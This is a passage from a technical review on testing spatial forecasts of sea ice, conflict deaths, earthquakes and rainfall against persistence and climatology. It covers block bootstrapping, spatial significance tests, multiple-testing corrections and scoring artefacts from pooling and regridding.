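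Anomaly persistence is a weaker baseline without damping. *Seasonal Forecasting of Pan-Arctic Sea Ice with State Space Model* (2025) tested a neural network against undamped anomaly persistence, which predicted too much ice in all twelve months. The baseline's ice-edge errors were relatively low from December to May, when the ice is thicker and more stable, so it is probably harder to beat in those months than in summer.

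### The first ten days

Weather moves the ice edge, so wind forecasts should improve ice forecasts even over a few days, but physics-based ice models often fail to benefit because they start with ice in the wrong place. *MET-AICE v1.0* (Palerme, Röhrs and colleagues, 2025) compared three such models in the European Arctic with persistence, which reuses the previous day's satellite map. One day ahead, no model beat persistence in any month unless its initial error was corrected.

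MET-AICE is a neural network whose inputs are the latest ice map and forecasts of wind and temperature. In its first year of operation, on a 5-km grid, its root-mean-square error was about 31% lower than that of persistence over lead times of one to ten days, which is a skill score of roughly 0.5 on squared error. Palerme and colleagues also divided the IIEE by the length of the observed edge to get an average distance between the forecast and observed ice edges. This distance was about 32% smaller for MET-AICE than for persistence.

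The edge result matters more because smoothing hardly affects it. When the researchers blurred the previous day's map, its root-mean-square error fell by as much as 8.4%, but its edge error fell by no more than 0.5%, and too much blurring made the edge worse. Smoothing might explain a little of the improvement in root-mean-square error from a network trained on squared error, but not its more accurate ice edge.

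The choice of observations matters much more. Norwegian analysts draw ice charts by hand, using radar images where they can. When Palerme and colleagues used these charts as both the outcome and the persistence forecast, MET-AICE did worse than persistence at one and two days. At one day, it beat persistence on only 28% of days. From three to ten days its edge error was about 23% lower than persistence's on average, but at three days it still did worse from July to September. MET-AICE was trained on satellite estimates, which differ most from the charts near the end of summer. Someone who navigates by the charts would therefore do better to rely on the latest chart than on MET-AICE for the next day or two.

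The accuracy of a persistence forecast also depends on the map it repeats. *Arctic E2E* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that forecasts ice and the upper ocean on a 12-km grid directly from satellite signals and measurements in the water. Seven days ahead, the network's root-mean-square error for ice concentration was lower in all four seasons than that of a persistence forecast, which repeated the network's own estimate of the current ice.

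The comparison shows that the network improves on its own starting point. A stricter test would compare the network with the best ice map available when the forecast began.

Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, also report that a machine-learning model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had substantially lower ice-edge errors than the centre's physics-based model at both poles. The comparison used a half-degree grid and covered June to December 2023. Beating the physics-based model is a weak test at short lead times, however, because in the Norwegian comparison, which covered 2022 to 2024, that model did not beat persistence until after day three.

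### From weeks to the September minimum

Sea ice forecasts for the weeks ahead looked more impressive before damped anomaly persistence became available as a benchmark. Niraula and Goessling summarise earlier tests of forecasts for 1999–2010, in which the unchanged map beat the physics-based systems for the first three or four days and the best system beat climatology until about day 45. The best system therefore seemed to have about six weeks of skill, but their damped forecast was about as good in the Arctic and better in the Antarctic. Bias correction would probably have improved the physics-based forecasts, which had none, so the result doesn't rule out six weeks of skill.

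The null model, a damped forecast, did worse on a coarser grid. On the original 25-km grid, it still beat climatology after 60 days in the Arctic. After interpolation to the 1.5-degree grid used for the physics-based systems, its advantage had disappeared by about that time. Interpolating the ice edge onto a coarse grid can blur or shift it, whereas averaging over blocks keeps the total area of ice.

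Machine learning does better at longer lead times. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IceBench-S2S*, tested nine networks on daily Arctic ice from 2020 to 2024, with 25-km cells. These are the root-mean-square errors, with concentration on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Forecast | Over 7 days | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged map | 0.049 | 0.199 |
| Climatology | 0.107 | 0.109 |
| Damped anomaly persistence | 0.042 | 0.103 |
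| Best single network | 0.066 | 0.087 |
| Ensemble of four networks | Not tested | 0.078 |

Over seven days, every network did worse than persistence, which assumes the ice map stays unchanged. Much of this is because the framework first compresses each map to 1,024 numbers. Even before any forecasting, restoring the map from those numbers gives a mean squared error of about 0.0031, which is larger than the seven-day persistence error of 0.0025.

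Over 180 days, the ensemble has a squared-error skill score of 0.85 against the unchanged map and 0.43 against damped anomaly persistence. A score of 0.43 is still a substantial gain. The score against the unchanged map is about twice as large mainly because that map ignores the seasons, for example by predicting March's ice for September. All the models did worst in the melting season, when ships most need forecasts.

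For September, the lead time at which models do best is also surprisingly long. Bushuk and colleagues collected retrospective forecasts of September extent from 17 physics-based and 17 statistical models, mostly for 2001–2020. Most beat the trend alone. Against damped anomaly persistence, the results depended on the starting date:

| Forecast from | Retrospective forecasts by individual models | Median of forecasts made in real time |
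|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Most win | Wins slightly |
| 1 July | Most win | Does not win |
| 1 August | About half win | Does not win |
| 1 September | Most lose | Not reported |

The last column comes from *Forecast Skill of the Arctic Sea Ice Outlook 2008–2022*, which evaluates forecasts that groups submitted before the outcome was known. The median forecast had a root-mean-square error of 0.48 million km² when made in June, 0.52 million in July and 0.36 million in August. The August forecast is the most accurate, but unlike the June forecast it does not beat damped anomaly persistence, probably because the August anomaly is a much better predictor of September ice than the June anomaly.

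The real-time results are less encouraging than the retrospective ones, possibly because retrospective forecasters already know what happened. Bushuk and colleagues warn that some methods for correcting bias may also use data from years after the forecast. The two collections contain different models and years, which could also contribute to the gap.

Forecasts for the seas off Alaska and Siberia were about as skilful as those for the whole Arctic, but forecasts for the Canadian, Atlantic and central Arctic regions were less skilful. Physics-based and statistical models did about equally well on total extent, but the physics-based models were better for regions and individual cells.

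### A conflict map of mostly zeros

ViEWS, a system led by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), forecasts deaths in armed conflict. Its grid, PRIO-GRID, has cells half a degree wide, or about 55 km at the equator. The great majority of cells have no battle deaths in a typical month.

The first ViEWS competition asked teams to predict changes in the number of deaths. The second, set up by Hegre, Vesco and colleagues in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), asked them to predict the number itself and state how uncertain it was. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one entry, teams forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025 before the outcomes were known. They could make forecasts for countries or grid cells.

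Suppose 100 of 10,000 cells have deaths this month and 100 have deaths next month, with 60 cells in both groups. Forecasting "no deaths" everywhere gives 100 errors, an accuracy of 99%. Persistence gives 40 misses and 40 false alarms, an accuracy of 99.2%, so a perfect forecast would be only 0.8 percentage points more accurate. Persistence beats "no deaths" here because more than half of the violent cells stay violent. If outbreaks were short enough that fewer than half did, "no deaths" would be more accurate.

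Predicting the number of deaths instead of yes or no does not remove the problem. Suppose a cell has a 5% chance of 40 deaths and a 95% chance of none. Forecasting the expected number, 2, gives an expected absolute error of 0.05 × 38 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.8, while forecasting 0 gives only 0.05 × 40 = 2. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, which is zero wherever deaths are less likely than not, so a forecaster scores better by forecasting zero even after correctly identifying such a cell as dangerous.

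Forecasting changes in deaths has the same effect. A cell without deaths this month will most likely have none next month, so the median change is zero.

Forecasting the expected value of 2 deaths gives only a slightly lower expected squared error than forecasting zero (76 compared with 80), and one unexpectedly deadly month elsewhere could easily hide the difference.

Asking for a full range of outcomes is better. A common score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

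$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|$$

Here $y$ is the observed number, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and lower scores are better. A forecast that gives the correct 5% and 95% chances has an expected CRPS of 1.9, compared with 2.0 for a forecast of certain zero, so the correct forecast now scores better, but only by 5%. In cells where every forecast correctly gives zero, all scores are zero, so adding more of these cells shrinks the average difference between forecasts but leaves the skill score unchanged.

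The empty map is easier to beat when forecasts are for whole countries, even if the forecaster has no more information than before. Suppose a country has 50 of these cells and violence in each is independent. There is a 92% chance of deaths somewhere in the country, and the median total is 80. A forecast of 80 has an expected absolute error of about 48, compared with 100 for a forecast of zero.

Violence in one cell is not independent of violence in others. If war breaks out in all of a country's cells at once or in none, the country will also have many months with no deaths, and zero will be a strong forecast for it. A team that adds up its cell forecasts therefore also has to predict how often cells become violent together.

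A conflict forecast can get a country's total deaths exactly right but be wrong at the cell level because it puts them in the wrong province. That might be good enough for a foreign ministry, but not for an aid agency deciding where to send food. Country forecasts also face a strong null model, which predicts the recent death toll for a country already at war and zero deaths for a country at peace.

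The competition's rules make it a demanding test because nobody could tune a forecast to the outcome. To show skill, an entry would still have to beat both a forecast of no deaths and one based on the recent record of the same places. Beating them for countries would not establish skill for grid cells.

### Why earthquakes need a longer record

Earthquake forecasters usually predict a rate for each cell, such as 0.02 earthquakes above a given magnitude in five years. The most recent map is a poor null model because most places that will have a large earthquake did not have one recently. A map of past seismicity, which is a kind of climatology, uses decades of earthquakes and spreads each one over its surroundings, so nearby cells get a positive rate too.

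The standard comparison is the information gain per earthquake, associated with Rhoades, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient testing of earthquake forecasting models*. For forecasts A and B and $N$ observed earthquakes, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i} - \frac{A - B}{N}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the rates that the two forecasts gave for the cell of earthquake $i$, and $A$ and $B$ are their total expected numbers. The second term stops a forecaster from gaining by raising the rate everywhere. If both totals are the same and forecast A gave twice the rate in the cell of every earthquake, the gain is ln 2 = 0.69. If it gave twice the rate for six earthquakes and half the rate for four, the gain is only 0.14.

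Empty cells affect this score only through the totals, so a forecaster gets no separate credit for each correct zero. The last map cannot be used as a forecast because the score takes the logarithm of the forecast rate, and a single earthquake in a cell with a rate of zero would make the score minus infinity.

A smoothed map of past earthquakes has been a strong null model. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) tests models that forecasters submit before the earthquakes happen. In its 2006–2010 California experiment, a smoothed map was the most informative forecast, ahead of models that also used mapped faults or measurements of how the crust deforms. Another smoothed map did best overall among three statistical models in the first two years of a global test.

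In other tests, models that used additional information did better. A global model that combines past seismicity with deformation of the crust was the most informative of four over two years, and in Italy smoothed seismicity alone did worse than models with a much longer earthquake history and fault data. In New Zealand, the Canterbury earthquakes struck a region with little earlier seismicity, and smoothed maps did better when forecasters updated them more often. Additional information hasn't helped reliably, though, and a few years with a few large earthquakes provide too little evidence to show whether it usually does.

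For forecasts over days, a better null model includes aftershocks. Epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) models do this by raising the expected earthquake rate after each earthquake and then letting it decline. A model that beats a fixed map in the week after a large earthquake may do so only because it predicts aftershocks. Most ETAS versions draw each magnitude independently of earlier earthquakes, so they give little help in predicting which earthquake will be large.

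Long-term earthquake forecasts differ most in where they place earthquakes. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) found the spatial test the most useful for finding weaknesses, while the magnitude test rejected no forecast even over 57 years. In contrast, *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) found that the test for differences in information gain rejects equal skill too often, including for every pair among five models.

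### How cell size affects an earthquake test

Larger cells can make two earthquake forecasts harder to tell apart, depending on where the forecasts differ. Suppose a fault zone covers 20% of a region. Forecast A places 80% of the expected earthquakes there, and forecast B spreads the same total evenly across the region. If A is right, its expected gain over B is 0.83 per earthquake.

If each fault cell is merged with an equally large cell outside the zone, the merged cells cover 40% of the region, and A forecasts 85% of earthquakes in them. A's expected gain falls to 0.43. On the fine grid, the expected average gain would be two standard errors above zero after about 7 independent earthquakes, while the coarse grid would need 12 or 13. For large earthquakes, recording the additional events could take years.

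Merging cells does not weaken the test where the ratio between the two forecasts is the same throughout the merged block. A grid with small cells near faults and large ones in quiet areas could therefore save computation without making the test much weaker. If cells are very small, an error of a few kilometres in an earthquake's recorded position can put it in the wrong cell.

Cell size can also change a score without changing the forecast. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024), a benchmark for neural networks, has a spatial test that takes the share of earthquakes forecast for each cell where one occurred, then averages the logarithms of those shares. The cells are 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01 degrees wide, depending on the earthquake catalogue. Splitting a 0.1-degree cell into 100 cells of 0.01 degrees with equal rates leaves the forecast unchanged but lowers the logarithm by ln 100, or about 4.6. This drop cancels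 out when researchers compare two models on the same grid, but they cannot compare raw scores from different grids.

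## How can one tell that a win over persistence is not chance or an artefact?

A daily rainfall map of 1,000 × 1,000 cells provides far fewer than a million independent comparisons between a model and persistence. One misplaced storm causes errors in thousands of neighbouring cells, and a slow-moving weather pattern can favour the same forecast for a week. Too little evidence is therefore harder to notice here than in earthquake forecasting, where forecasters count single events.

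### How much evidence is on a map?

Take the squared error of persistence minus that of the model in each of $n$ cells. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of these differences and $c$ the average correlation between pairs of cells. The standard error of the map's average difference, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

For a million independent cells, this is $s/1000$. If $c is just 0.01$, it is $s/10$, the same as for 100 independent cells. Adding cells to the same region hardly reduces it, because the effective number of independent cells can never exceed $1/c$.

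Successive dates overlap in a similar way. If the differences have a correlation of $r$ from one date to the next, and this fades by the same factor with each further date, $N$ dates are worth about

$$N\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent ones. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), which tests AI weather models trained on simulated climate, applies this correction at every grid point. With $r = 0.6$, 360 days are worth only 90.

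### Resampling blocks of dates

A method called the moving block bootstrap allows for both kinds of dependence:

1. Score the model and persistence on the same cells and dates, at every scale of interest.
2. Average the errors over the map, so that each date has one pair of scores per scale.
3. Subtract the model's error from that of persistence for each date.
4. List all the runs of, say, 12 consecutive dates. These are the blocks.
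5. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original. Keep all the scores from a date together.
6. Recalculate the average difference, or the skill score, at each scale.
7. Repeat the last two steps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results at each scale form the interval.

Correlation between neighbouring cells does not invalidate this test because the whole map counts as one result. Resampling blocks of consecutive dates instead of single dates preserves the runs of days that favour one forecast.

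Taking differences between the two forecasts' scores removes much of the variation they share, since some days are hard for both. If the two series of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has only a tenth of the variance it would have if they were independent. Separate intervals for the model and persistence can therefore overlap even when the difference in their scores is clear. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that many people misread overlapping intervals as a tie.

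They suggest a block length of about three times the fourth root of the number of dates, which is 12 days for a year of daily forecasts, and advise trying other lengths too. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses 30-day blocks and checks the results with 10-day and 60-day blocks.

In an example with a million cells and 360 days, persistence has an average squared error of 1.00 and the model 0.97, so the model's skill score is 0.03. The differences in squared error in single cells have a standard deviation of 2.4 and an average correlation of 0.01 between cells, so their daily map averages have a standard deviation of 0.24. These averages have a correlation of 0.6 from one day to the next.

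| Treated as independent | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell on every date | 0.0001 | 0.0298 to 0.0302 |
| Every date | 0.013 | 0.005 to 0.055 |
| Blocks of 12 dates | 0.023 | −0.016 to 0.076 |

The blocked interval includes zero, so a year of forecasts is not enough to tell whether this model beats persistence, although the first two intervals suggest that it definitely does. Even the blocked interval is a little too narrow, because the blocks split some runs of similar days. The correct interval for this correlation is −0.020 to 0.080.

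Pohle and colleagues measured the same problem in simulations with 400 dates and a correlation of 0.6 between successive scores. Intervals that should have contained the true skill score 90% of the time did so 57% of the time when they resampled single dates, and 86% of the time when they resampled blocks. With 100 dates, the block intervals contained the true score only 78% of the time. *Testing the tests* (Gilleland, Hering and colleagues, 2018) also found that block methods handle dependence well but need large samples. A single winter of forecasts may therefore be too short for a reliable interval, even with blocks.

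### Testing a single map

Land-change modellers often have only one forecast date, so they cannot resample across dates. In 2011, Amanda Hering and Marc Genton published a test that estimates spatial dependence from a single map, adapting a method economists use to compare time-series forecasts. Hering's thesis, *Space-time forecasting and evaluation of wind speed with statistical tests* (2010), applied it to daily winds at more than 100 sites in Oklahoma.

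SpatialVx's *Test for Equal Predictive Ability on Average Over a Regularly Gridded Space*, the documentation for a software version, describes four steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the two forecasts' errors in every cell.
2. Measure how much these differences vary between pairs of cells at each distance, after removing any broad trend across the map.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the result. This gives the covariance $C(h)$ between cells a distance $h$ apart, for example $s^2e^{-h/a}$.
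4. Divide the average difference by its standard error. If the forecasts are equally good, the result should follow a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 is unlikely.

Gilleland (2014), in *A spatial prediction comparison test for competing models*, gives the squared standard error as the average covariance over all pairs of cells:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} C(h_{ij})$$

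With the exponential curve, the correlations around one cell of a large map add up to about $2\pi a^2$, where $a$ is in cell widths. If $a$ is 40 cells, the sum is about 10,000, so a million cells are worth roughly 100 independent ones. Halving the cell width quadruples both the number of cells and this sum. **A finer grid over the same region therefore adds almost no evidence.**

Of the methods Gilleland and colleagues compared in 2018, the time-series version of the test handled dependence best. Its result can still be misleading if the error measure is flawed. In an example from Gilleland, one forecast has the right ups and downs but is off by ten time steps, and the other is nearly flat. The flat forecast is significantly better by absolute error, but the difference is no longer significant with a measure that allows for shifts in time. *Testing competing precipitation forecasts accurately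 and efficiently* (Gilleland, 2013) introduces two measures that allow for displaced rain.

Yun, Zhang and Li point out that the test gives one result for the whole map and does not compare individual places. It also cannot show how the model would perform in another period. The slowdown in building around Chicago after 2011 affected many cells but was a single event. A land-change model that beats persistence over one decade might lose to it over the next, and no analysis of a single map can estimate that risk.

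### Many cells, thresholds and window widths

Researchers often test every cell to find where a model beats persistence, then mark the significant cells with dots. If the two forecasts are equally good everywhere, a test at the 5% level will mark about 500 of 10,000 cells. Neighbouring cells share errors, so the false results tend to form patches that look like regions of real skill. Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, calls this uncorrected cell-by-cell testing the dominant approach in meteorology and climatology.

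One alternative is to test once whether the whole map contains more significant cells than chance would produce. Ventura, Paciorek and Risbey (2004), in *Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses when conducting multiple tests*, explain that such a test does not identify the cells. In an example with 3,024 locations, they report overwhelming evidence of change somewhere on the map but no indication of where.

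They recommend controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those declared significant. The calculation uses each test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the forecasts are equally good. To keep the rate below 5% in $m$ tests, one sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $0.05/m$. That result and all with smaller p-values count as significant.

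Suppose a researcher tests ten window widths and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.030 and 0.041, plus four above 0.1. Six are below 0.05. The limit for each p-value is 0.005 times its rank, counting from the smallest. The third p-value is below its limit of 0.015, but the fourth is above its limit of 0.020, and all the later ones also exceed their limits. Three widths are therefore significant. The stricter Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/10 = 0.005 and leaves two.

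Risser, Paciorek and Stone (2017), in *Spatially-Dependent Multiple Testing Under Model Misspecification*, warn that general-purpose corrections for controlling false discoveries can miss many real effects.

For a graph of skill against scale, it is more useful to widen the intervals until they form a band that should contain the whole curve. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The Bonferroni correction raises this to 2.81 for 10 scales and 3.48 for 100, so testing ten times as many scales widens the intervals by only about a quarter. In simulations by Pohle and colleagues with 400 dates and 24 comparisons, uncorrected blocked intervals with a nominal level of 90% contained all the true values only 16% of the time, while corrected ones did so 81% of the time.

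The correction has limits on a large map. Pohle and colleagues compared temperature forecasts at 35,200 grid points over Europe with only one year of dates. Their theory does not cover so many comparisons with so few dates, so they present the maps as exploratory. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* also describes its many uncorrected differences as exploratory.

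### Skill that comes from the climate

A longer test reduces chance errors, but it makes an artefact look more certain. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where the weather is unpredictable, so a forecaster can only draw at random from each island's own climate. The forecasts have no skill on either island, but pooling them produces a positive score.

They use temperature, but rainfall gives simpler numbers. Suppose it rains on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, as in the two regions of the earlier climatology example. The forecaster predicts rain at random on each island, as often as it occurs there. The score in the table is Gilbert's chance-corrected measure, now called the equitable threat score.

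| 100 days on each island | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet island | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Dry island | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| Pooled | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.47 |

In the pooled table, half the days are rainy, so chance seems to explain only 50 hits. The other 32 come from knowing which island is wet.

Hamill and Juras found the same effect in 25 winters of real rainfall forecasts for the United States. For rain above 5 mm, the pooled score was 0.415. When they divided the grid points into six classes by how often such rain falls, scored each class separately and averaged the results, the score dropped to about 0.28.

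Pooling also gives some places more weight than others. In another of their examples, the forecasts have no skill on one island and a score of 0.53 on the other, where the event is about eleven times as common. The combined score is 0.50, because more than 98% of the hits are on the second island.

The problem remains when persistence is the null model. If each day's weather on the two islands is independent of the day before, persistence produces the same table as the random forecasts and is right on 164 of 200 days. A forecast that always gives rain on the wet island and never on the dry one is right on 180. This forecast has a skill score of 0.44 against persistence, although it is the same every day. A neural network could get the same result by memorising each place's climate, so a test over varied terrain needs local climatology as a second null model.

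Hamill and Juras suggest scoring places with similar climates separately, or defining the event by a local percentile, such as rain above the level each cell exceeds on 10% of days. They also advise checking that a climatological forecast scores zero before testing anything else. This is harder with small samples, because an average calculated from the test period itself fits that period too well and makes the model's skill look too low.

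In 2025, a referee of the global rainfall study by Skok and Kosovelj objected to any single score for regions with such different rainfall. The referee cited work by Mittermaier in which forecasts scored high over the islands and seas around Indonesia, but persistence scored even higher.

### Different data and different grids

Persistence also scores too low if its map and the verifying map come from different data sources. Suppose two producers each map a landscape as forest or farmland, both are right in 85% of cells, and their errors are independent. Even if nothing changes on the ground, the maps agree in only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cells. Persistence then appears to be wrong in about a quarter of cells, and a model trained to reproduce the second producer's maps could beat it without predicting any real change.

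Using one source for both maps can cause the opposite problem, making a model look worse than persistence when the two are equally accurate. Suppose both have a true squared error of 1.0, and every observed map has measurement error with a variance of 0.2. If the errors on the two dates are independent, persistence scores 1.4 and the model 1.2, a skill score of 0.14. If the instrument makes exactly the same errors on both dates, they cancel out for persistence, which then scores 1.0. The model still scores 1.2, so its skill score falls to −0.20.

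According to a verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, researchers can ignore observation errors if these are much smaller than the forecast errors. This condition is least likely to hold at short lead times, when persistence is most accurate. Comparing the two sources on the same date shows how much they differ. If the difference is about as large as the model's advantage, the researcher should repeat the test with one source for both maps, and ideally also with independent observations.

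Regridding can create skill too. In the earlier example, half of each cell's variance is shared with its neighbours and half is local noise. The "model" could be just the latest map, transferred to the comparison grid by software that replaces each cell with the average of four cells, including itself. If the persistence map is left unchanged, the squared error at grid scale falls from 2.0 to 1.4, and a forecast that contains only the latest map gets a skill score of 0.30.

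The safest approach is to put the persistence map through every step that the model's output goes through. Converting both maps to a coarser grid should preserve total amounts, as the referee of Skok and Kosovelj also recommended. Picking the nearest value for one map and averaging the other would repeat the mistake.

### Choosing the scale afterwards

Suppose a model and persistence are equally good at ten scales, and the results at these scales are independent. At the scale that favours the model most, the model will appear to beat persistence by about 1.5 standard errors on average. The chance that at least one scale passes a one-sided test at the 5% level is 40%. Results at neighbouring scales are usually similar, which lowers this chance, but it rises if researchers also choose among thresholds, lead times and regions.

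A researcher who reports only the best scale exaggerates the model's skill. The researcher can instead choose the scale in advance based on the forecast's intended use, as Météo-France did when it fixed its radius at 50 km. If there is no obvious use, the researcher can choose the scale on one half of the dates and test it on the other, leaving a gap between the halves so that the same weather does not appear in both.

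### A procedure

These steps guard against most of the problems:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the null models, thresholds, scales, region and dates. Include persistence, local climatology and, for anything that moves, advected persistence.
2. Choose the observations and a common grid, and process the model and the null models in the same way.
3. Test the software on cases with a known answer. Climatology should have zero skill against itself, and so should the latest map after it has gone through the model's processing. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* ran its diagnostics on artificial errors with no dependence to make sure that they found none.
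4. Plot the scores of the model and every null model against scale on the same graph.
5. Resample blocks of dates and plot the difference between the model and each null model, with a band that allows for the number of scales.
6. Find the scale at which the model and persistence cross in each resample, and report the middle 95% of these values.

The last step might give a null resolution of 1.0 km with an interval from 0.6 to 1.8 km. If the curves never cross in 8% of the resamples, the report should include that figure, because omitting those cases would make the crossing look more certain than it is. When the curves cross more than once, the researcher should list the ranges of scale in which the model beats persistence.

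The same approach works when the better forecast changes with lead time. Pohle and colleagues compared the AI model Pangu-Weather, with a statistical method added to estimate its uncertainty, against the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI forecasts of European temperature were significantly better up to about 100 hours ahead, and the physics-based ones were significantly better beyond about 150 hours. Between those lead times, the difference was not significant over a year of forecasts.
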